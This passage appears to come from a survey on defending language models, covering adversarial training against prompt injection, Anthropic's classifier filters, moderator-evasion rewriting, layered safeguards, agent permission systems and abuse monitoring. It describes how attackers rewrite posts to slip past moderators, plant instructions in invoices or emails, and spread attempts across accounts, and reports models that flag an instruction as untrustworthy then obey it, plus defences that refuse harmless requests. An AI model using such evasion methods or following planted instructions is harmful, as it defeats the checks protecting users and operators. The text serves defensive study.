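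In the first stage, an attacking model learns to write instructions that mislead an undefended model. It earns an extra reward for strategies that its earlier attacks don't explain. This reward is meant to prevent the lack of variety that Liu and colleagues saw in their attacker. In their own tests, He and colleagues had seen a similar failure. After they trained a model on attacks from an attacker without this reward, one unfamiliar family of attacks succeeded 30.7 percent of the time, up from 25.7 percent.

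In the second stage, the defender trains on the collected attacks and receives separate rewards for avoiding the attacker's task, completing the user's task and reasoning properly. Its reasoning must identify any text meant to redirect it and show that its next action follows from the user's request alone.

| Defence on Qwen3-4B | Adaptive attack success | User's task completed under adaptive attack | User's task completed without attack |
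|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| MetaSecAlign | 12.5% | 69.2% | 64.9% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |

These attack rates are averages over six adaptive attacks. The most effective attack beat RETA in 3 of 40 cases, so the true rate on cases like these could be as high as 18 percent. RETA was the hardest to attack, but MetaSecAlign completed more of the users' tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap in adaptive attack success was much smaller, with RETA at 3.75 percent and MetaSecAlign at 5 percent.

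The reasoning appears to be important to the method. In an earlier experiment with simpler training, adding it cut the success rate of unfamiliar fixed attacks from 19.6 to 4.2 percent. It also raised the share of tasks the model completed when not under attack from 49.5 to 54.6 percent, still below the undefended model's 61.9 percent. The success rate of the strongest adaptive attack fell from 40 to 27.5 percent, but this was a drop from 16 cases to 11 and could be due to chance.

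When RETA failed, the model sometimes wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out. In the password test, Opus 4.6 similarly declined to share the password and then revealed it. RETA's training scores the reasoning and the final outcome, but doesn't check that each action agrees with the reasoning before it. He et al. suggest adding this check. They tested only single sessions, so they didn't test attacks that plant false information in an agent's memory for later use.

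### Resistance and adaptability on the same model

A model that ignored everything in its context could not be manipulated in this way, but it would also be useless. A defence should therefore be judged by how much adaptability it removes as well as how much resistance it adds. Four of the studies measured both on Llama 3.1 8B. Their tests differ too much to rank the defences, but each row shows how both changed in the same model.

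| Defence | Attack success, before and after | Usefulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | Gradual multi-turn attack: 77.0% → 31.0% | Harmless requests refused: 9.0% → 28.0% |
| SafeEnd | Gradual multi-turn attack: 77.0% → 0% | Harmless requests refused: 9.0% → 9.2% |
| Self-play | Disguised harmful requests: 67.5% → 21.4% | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered: 98.4% → 93.6% |
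| Many-shot fine-tuning | Bad answers after 48 examples, set 1: 44% → 2% | Learning a new pattern from examples: essentially unchanged |
| RETA | Six adaptive attacks: 14.2% → 3.75% | Tasks completed without attack: 48.5% → 45.4% |

The side effects can be far worse than any of these. Liu and colleagues also tested latent adversarial training, which trains a model to stay safe while an adversary disturbs its internal states. It almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but the model then answered only 0.4 percent of the harmless requests in XSTest, down from 92.4 percent.

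Their own method involves a trade-off between conversation quality and resistance to attacks. Self-play alone reduced Qwen2.5 14B's score in a test of conversation quality from 36.9 to 21.0. Mixing in ordinary conversations brought the score back up to 38.1, but it also raised the success rate of attacks with disguised requests from 27.2 to 37.2 percent. A developer can get results between these by changing the share of ordinary conversations in the training data.

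Of these tests, only Ackerman and Panickssery's measures in-context learning directly. The model saw strings of zeros and ones, each followed by the words "evens" and "odds" in the matching order, and had to work out the rule without instructions. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original, which is good evidence that a model can resist a harmful pattern and still learn a harmless one. But the training had included number sequences to protect this ability, so the result may not extend to other things people teach through examples, such as a company's writing style. In ordinary conversations, two automated judges preferred the original model's answers to the fine-tuned model's by more than two to one.

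Agents face a harder version of the problem because they often need information from a source whose instructions they shouldn't follow. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the amount and account number have to come from the invoice. He et al. found that RETA sometimes rejected this kind of information as unsafe and abandoned the user's task, even when there was no attack.

A developer can test for both kinds of loss before adopting a defence. For a model that sorts complaints, the developer could invent new department codes and compare the model's accuracy with and without the defence. For an agent that pays invoices, the test could include honest invoices, invoices with planted instructions and genuine corrections to the amount due. The agent should pay the right amount each time, so a defence that makes it stop paying also fails the test.

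## Defending with filters, permissions and monitoring

Some inputs will probably still get harmful output from a model, however well its developer trains it. Software around the model can hold back an answer the model has written or block an action it has requested. The provider can also look for attackers across many conversations. A deployer would usually start with filters, add permissions if the model can take actions, and then set up monitoring.

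### How a filter learns what to block

A filter, or classifier, is a program that decides whether a prompt or an answer is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains language models to do this. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. The list for chemical weapons allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

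A model without refusal training then writes requests and answers for every category on the list. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, so the filter learns to recognise a subject in many forms. They also include many harmless requests to limit over-refusal. When a new danger appears, they can change the list and generate new training data without waiting for real examples.

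The original system had two filters. The input filter checked the prompt before the model answered. The output filter checked the answer as the model wrote it and, after every token, estimated the chance that the whole answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the software stopped the answer. Users could start reading at once, but they might see some harmful text before the software stopped it. During one test, a software fault let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer, which testing the classifier alone would not have revealed.

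Anthropic's 2025 announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports a test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Filters cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent and increased computing cost by 23.7 percent. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, although a difference that small could be due to chance in the sample of 5,000 conversations.

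People who could adapt their attacks did better than the prewritten prompts. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the task. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people had by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An earlier prototype had resisted universal jailbreaks for more than 3,000 hours, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

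### Reading the request and the answer together

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that some attacks got past the original system because neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful on its own. They replaced its separate prompt and answer filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation before it.

Attacks of this kind often make the model's answers worse. When the researchers used two of them on Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science exam fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find others that harm the answers less.

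The exchange classifier cost 50 percent more to run than the original pair of filters. The researchers reduced the cost by checking all traffic with a cheap filter and sending only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If the two filters cost *c*₁ and *c*₂ per exchange and the cheap one passes on a share *e*, then

average cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

In the initial two-stage system, the first filter used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10 percent of exchanges to it. The system therefore used, on average, about 43 percent of the compute needed to run the second filter on every exchange. In the final system, the first filter used almost no compute and passed on 5.5 percent of exchanges, so the average fell to about 5.5 percent, roughly an eighth of the initial system's.

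That first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a score from numbers the model has already produced while writing. If *h* is the model's internal state at a given token, the score is

*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. This is difficult because each training label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. The researchers average the score over 16 tokens so that one unusual token doesn't trigger the filter. They also weight each position's training error in proportion to exp(*z*), using the averaged score for *z*. Positions that the probe scores as harmful then contribute most to the total error, so giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful answer adds little to it. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

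The probe uses the kind of internal signal described in *Any-Depth Alignment*, which a model can produce even while it continues writing something harmful. The method requires access to the model's internal states, so a company that rents a model would depend on its provider for it. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external filters did.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries | Ordinary queries refused |
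|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe with exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as a serious weakness here if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1 percent of the computation needed to run the model.

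The saving is clear, but the improvement in security is less certain. At the original system's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal three or four weaknesses on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between rounds of testing, and the filters protected different models.

Anthropic describes the 0.05 percent refusal rate as an 87 percent drop from the original system's 0.38 percent. But the version of the older design in this comparison had a rate of only 0.073 percent, and both intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one. Most of the drop therefore came from something other than the new design.

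The results also depended on who did the testing. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but outside experts did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Nobody found one for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing, which covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Moderating text that people keep rewriting

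Online platforms have to recognise a much wider range of harmful text, and a person can reword a blocked post and submit it again. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 5,002 Chinese posts, including abuse, pornography, fraud and spam, that had escaped moderation until users reported them.

Seven leading general-purpose models, acting as moderators, missed an average of 38.4 percent of the original posts. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, then rewrote the posts over 12 rounds, using the moderator's decisions and reasons to improve its approach to each group of similar posts. A rewrite counted as a success only if the moderator missed it and a separate check found its harmful meaning still recognisable. By the end, the average success rate was 80.3 percent overall and about 73 percent against the three most resistant moderators, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and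 Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These rates don't estimate how much harmful text moderators miss in general, because all the posts had already escaped moderation once. The benchmark also has no harmless posts, so it can't show how often a moderator blocks them.

Success depended heavily on which model rewrote the posts. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek's rewrites succeeded 73.0 percent of the time, the smaller Qwen3-32B's 39.9 percent and GPT-5.5's 12.3 percent. Gemini had missed 37.1 percent of the original posts, so rewriting with GPT-5.5 worked less well than leaving them unchanged, mainly because GPT-5.5 refused or produced harmless versions.

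More training on ordinary moderation data didn't help much. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models on 5,000 labelled posts. The attacker's success rate fell from 92.2 to 89.1 percent against one model and rose slightly against the other two.

Using a different moderator helped more. Rewrites developed against one of the three most resistant moderators succeeded 72 to 77 percent of the time against that moderator and 49 to 55 percent of the time against the other two. This suggests that a second moderator would stop some, but far from all, of what the first let through.

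### What a second filter adds

Suppose each of two filters misses 10 percent of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1 percent. If the mistakes are correlated, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two filters' miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 percent of attacks get past both filters. The second filter stops only 45 percent of the attacks that get past the first, compared with 90 percent if the mistakes were independent.

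It makes sense to combine filters that work differently. Cunningham and colleagues found that two external filters' scores agreed more with each other than their probe's scores agreed with an external filter's. Combining the probe with one external filter also stopped more attacks than combining the two external filters.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured how much the failures of seven safeguards overlapped. They applied the safeguards to Vicuna 7B, an old open model with weak safety training, and attacked each safeguard separately with the same 100 harmful requests. The safeguards included a guard model (a classifier trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers), two probes, a filter for unusual text and an added safety instruction.

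The correlations between different safeguards' failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding pairs with the guard model. Much of this overlap arose because some requests were easy to get answered whatever protected the model, not because the safeguards shared blind spots. When the researchers attacked the model several times with no safeguards, the successes in different runs had an average correlation of 0.62. A deployer therefore can't tell from such a correlation alone which safeguards to combine.

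Attacking the assembled system gave more useful results.

| Protection for Vicuna 7B | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3.0% | 26% |
| The other six safeguards together | 57.3% | 82% |
| All seven together | 2.3% | 83% |

Adding six safeguards to the guard model reduced attack success by less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance, and more than tripled refusals of harmless requests. Those requests closely resembled harmful ones, so most users would see fewer refusals. On Llama 2, a second old model, none of 300 attack attempts succeeded against the full system, but the system refused all 100 harmless requests. Llama 2 refused half of them even without safeguards.

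Testing the safeguards separately overstated how well they would work together. Leaving out the guard model, the other six safeguards had all failed on the same 47.3 percent of requests when tested individually, but attacks succeeded 57.3 percent of the time when the six were combined. The full system also refused 23 harmless requests that no single safeguard had refused. Some safeguards alter the prompt or the way the model answers, which changes what the others check.

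The guard model's 3 percent also depended on the kind of attack. When another language model rewrote the requests based on the replies, 19 percent of attacks got past the guard model, although this attacker tried only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. The study used only small, old models and single messages, so its rates don't apply to current products. Still, a deployer should test the whole system with more than one kind of attacker, and keep an extra filter only if it stops enough attacks to justify the added refusals.

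### Limiting what an agent can do

An agent that handles documents or web pages may face the same attack many times. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which is no longer Anthropic's newest model. In coding tasks, planted instructions succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred, so a persistent attacker succeeded against most targets. Some targets were evidently much harder than others, since the last figure would have been over 99 percent if all targets had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent.

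An out-of-band defence is meant to limit the damage when this happens. Software outside the model checks each requested action against fixed rules, whatever instructions the model has received. Well-known examples are CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) and Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025).

CaMeL keeps untrusted text from changing the agent's plan. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the latest invoice to their accountant. The plan is to find the invoice, look up the accountant's address and send the email. An instruction hidden in the invoice can't add another step. CaMeL also labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it. If the recipient's address came from the invoice instead of the user's contacts, the software can block the email or ask the user.

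According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. They also report that no attack of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as much text, and a developer has to rebuild an agent to use it. Its designers showed that information could still leak through indirect effects of the program's behaviour.

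Progent checks each tool call an agent makes, without changing the agent's design. Its rules specify which tools the agent may use and with what inputs, for example allowing payments only to a named person. A simple program enforces the rules, but a second language model writes them for each task and can change them as new information arrives. An attacker might therefore manipulate that model into allowing a harmful action. In the designers' own tests on AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent.

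Narisetty and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for these defences comes from fixed attacks, as did the early evidence for the filters and trained models that later failed. They propose a test in which the attacker knows the rules and can try to influence the model, the data labels or the user who approves actions. The tester would measure how many harmful actions the agent took, how many of the user's tasks it completed, how often it asked for approval and the added cost.

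They ran a first version of this test on Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. It covered eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo applications, and they repeated it three times. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template aimed at the model that updates the rules.

| Application | Attack success: no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed: no defence | Progent, standard attack |
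|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |

Progent stopped most of the attacks, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks by more than half in Slack and by almost half in office work. No attack succeeded in the office tasks even without a defence, so Progent made the agent less useful there with no measured gain in security. The agent also made about 15 times as many language model calls per task with Progent as without it.

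The adaptive results are weak evidence that Progent resists a skilled attacker. In Slack, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because wording meant to persuade the rule-writing model was less persuasive to the agent. The researchers didn't test attacks that use only permitted actions, which are the obvious next step for an attacker. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds this kind of defence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

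Controls like these suit actions better than text because an action has a definite form. A payment has an amount and a recipient, and a program can check both against a rule before any money moves. Whether a paragraph is harmful depends on its meaning, which a program can't check with a simple rule. A planted document can make an agent write a misleading summary without the agent exceeding its permissions, and CaMeL doesn't try to prevent this.

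Some tasks also require untrusted text to influence an action. A user may want an agent to read an email and add any proposed meetings to the calendar. The software can require the user to approve each entry, but people who approve dozens of routine requests may stop reading them. Labels can also be wrong from the start, for example if a user pastes in a document without realising it contains instructions.

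### Monitoring, repair and restricted access

Permissions protect a user from other people's instructions. They do little to prevent misuse when the user is the attacker and can choose the permissions, as the GTG-1002 operators could when they ran Claude Code themselves. In that case, the provider has to detect the misuse.

A filter that checks one exchange at a time misses the pattern of repeated attempts. Jain and colleagues found that a defender's memory of earlier attempts sometimes helped it resist. The provider's records can serve a similar purpose, and an attacker can't erase them by opening a new chat.

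If a filter wrongly flagged 0.05 percent of an ordinary user's messages and these mistakes were independent, the chance of three or more in 20 messages would be about one in seven million. In practice they aren't independent, because a toxicology student may ask many harmless questions that the filter mistakes for dangerous ones. Several flags are therefore a good reason for a person to review an account, but not for software to close it.

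Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts. The whole test of Anthropic's latest filters took about 198,000 attempts, which would be only 198 per account across a thousand accounts. To notice such a campaign, a provider would have to connect the accounts, for example through payment details or nearly identical prompts. This requires keeping more information about every user, so the provider should limit who can see it and for how long.

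Filters and monitoring work well together because filters can make a jailbreak take longer to find, which gives the provider more time to notice the search. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, testers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks against the original filters. The only one found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. One long search doesn't establish a trend, and the final system's only serious weakness took 30 hours to find. Search time, which the UK AI Security Institute also records, is still worth measuring even if testers eventually get past every system.

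Once an attack succeeds, defenders need to repair the weakness quickly. Anthropic left its filters unchanged during the public challenge in 2025, so participants could keep working on the same target. Anthropic says that in normal use it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the filters and then update the filters. A repair that blocks only the original wording is unlikely to last, so testers should try new versions of the attack and check that related harmless requests still get answers.

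A provider can restrict a model's most dangerous abilities to approved users. Axios reported that OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, limiting the model's full cyber functions to a small group of testers. Checking identities outside the conversation addresses the kind of lie the GTG-1002 operators told, because claiming to work for a security firm is no longer enough. Someone could still steal an approved account or misuse their own, so providers need to monitor approved users too.

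Restricted access, repair and monitoring all require the provider to control the running system. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a copy can run it without filters and without the developer's knowledge, and the developer can't repair that copy later.

### Choosing defences for a public chatbot

For a chatbot that answers two million messages a day, has no tools and lets anyone open an account, the most serious risk is that it gives someone detailed help with a dangerous project. With no tools, it has no actions to limit, so the operator should begin with a filter that checks requests and answers together.

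The filter should cover only the few subjects where a single detailed answer could do great harm. Even a refusal rate of 0.05 percent would block 1,000 out of two million messages a day. If the filter also covered rude or mildly risky text, it would probably refuse many more, and the model's own training may be good enough to handle that text.

To test the filter, the operator should have people and models attack the complete chatbot, in long conversations and fresh sessions. They should repeat the attacks with the filter off to measure how much the filter helps. The test also needs difficult but harmless questions, such as those a chemistry teacher or a poison-control nurse might ask. An operator considering a second filter should repeat the whole test with both in place.

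The operator can test its monitoring by giving a test team several accounts and counting how many times they try to manipulate the chatbot before anyone notices. Volunteers with legitimate questions on the same subjects should use the chatbot during the same period, so the operator can also measure how often reviewers wrongly suspect them.

The operator should then drill the response team with an attack it hasn't seen and time how long the team takes to stop it. If the model has an ability too dangerous for the public, the operator can restrict that ability to approved users and have testers try to reach it from ordinary accounts.

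### Choosing defences for an agent that reads email

The main threat to an email agent is different because any stranger can send it text. The worst outcomes include sending private messages to an outsider and deleting mail. Permissions should come first here because they can prevent these actions even if the model follows a planted instruction.

The developer can start by removing tools that the agent doesn't need, such as permanent deletion. The agent could search the mailbox and write drafts freely, but would need approval to message anyone the user hadn't named in the request. It could add private calendar entries by itself, but would have to ask before inviting anyone. These rules are simple enough for a program to enforce without a language model writing new ones for each task.

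Testers who know the rules should send the agent emails with planted instructions, then inspect the mailbox, the calendar and the outgoing messages. Some attacks should use only permitted actions, for example by trying to get the agent to include private information in a reply the user requested. The test should also include ordinary work and genuine changes of plan, such as a colleague moving a meeting. Running the same test on an agent without the rules shows how many attacks the rules stop and how many legitimate tasks they block.

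Approvals need their own test. The developer can mix a few harmful requests into a normal day's approval requests and count how many of the harmful ones users accept. If users accept most of them, the developer should send users fewer routine requests or forbid the dangerous action altogether.

Training the model to resist planted instructions and filtering incoming mail can then reduce how often the agent attempts something harmful. The developer should test each defence with the permissions switched off as well as on, since the permissions could otherwise hide the fact that a filter doesn't work. Logs of every action let the operator spot the same planted text arriving in many mailboxes, block it and undo changes where possible. A practice attack on several test mailboxes would show how quickly the operator can do this.

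None of the permissions would stop the agent from giving its user a false summary. To measure that risk, testers can plant misleading claims in some emails, ask for summaries and check the summaries against the rest of the mailbox. If the agent often repeats the false claims, it should show the original email beside any summary that a user might act on, such as one reporting a change to a supplier's bank details.
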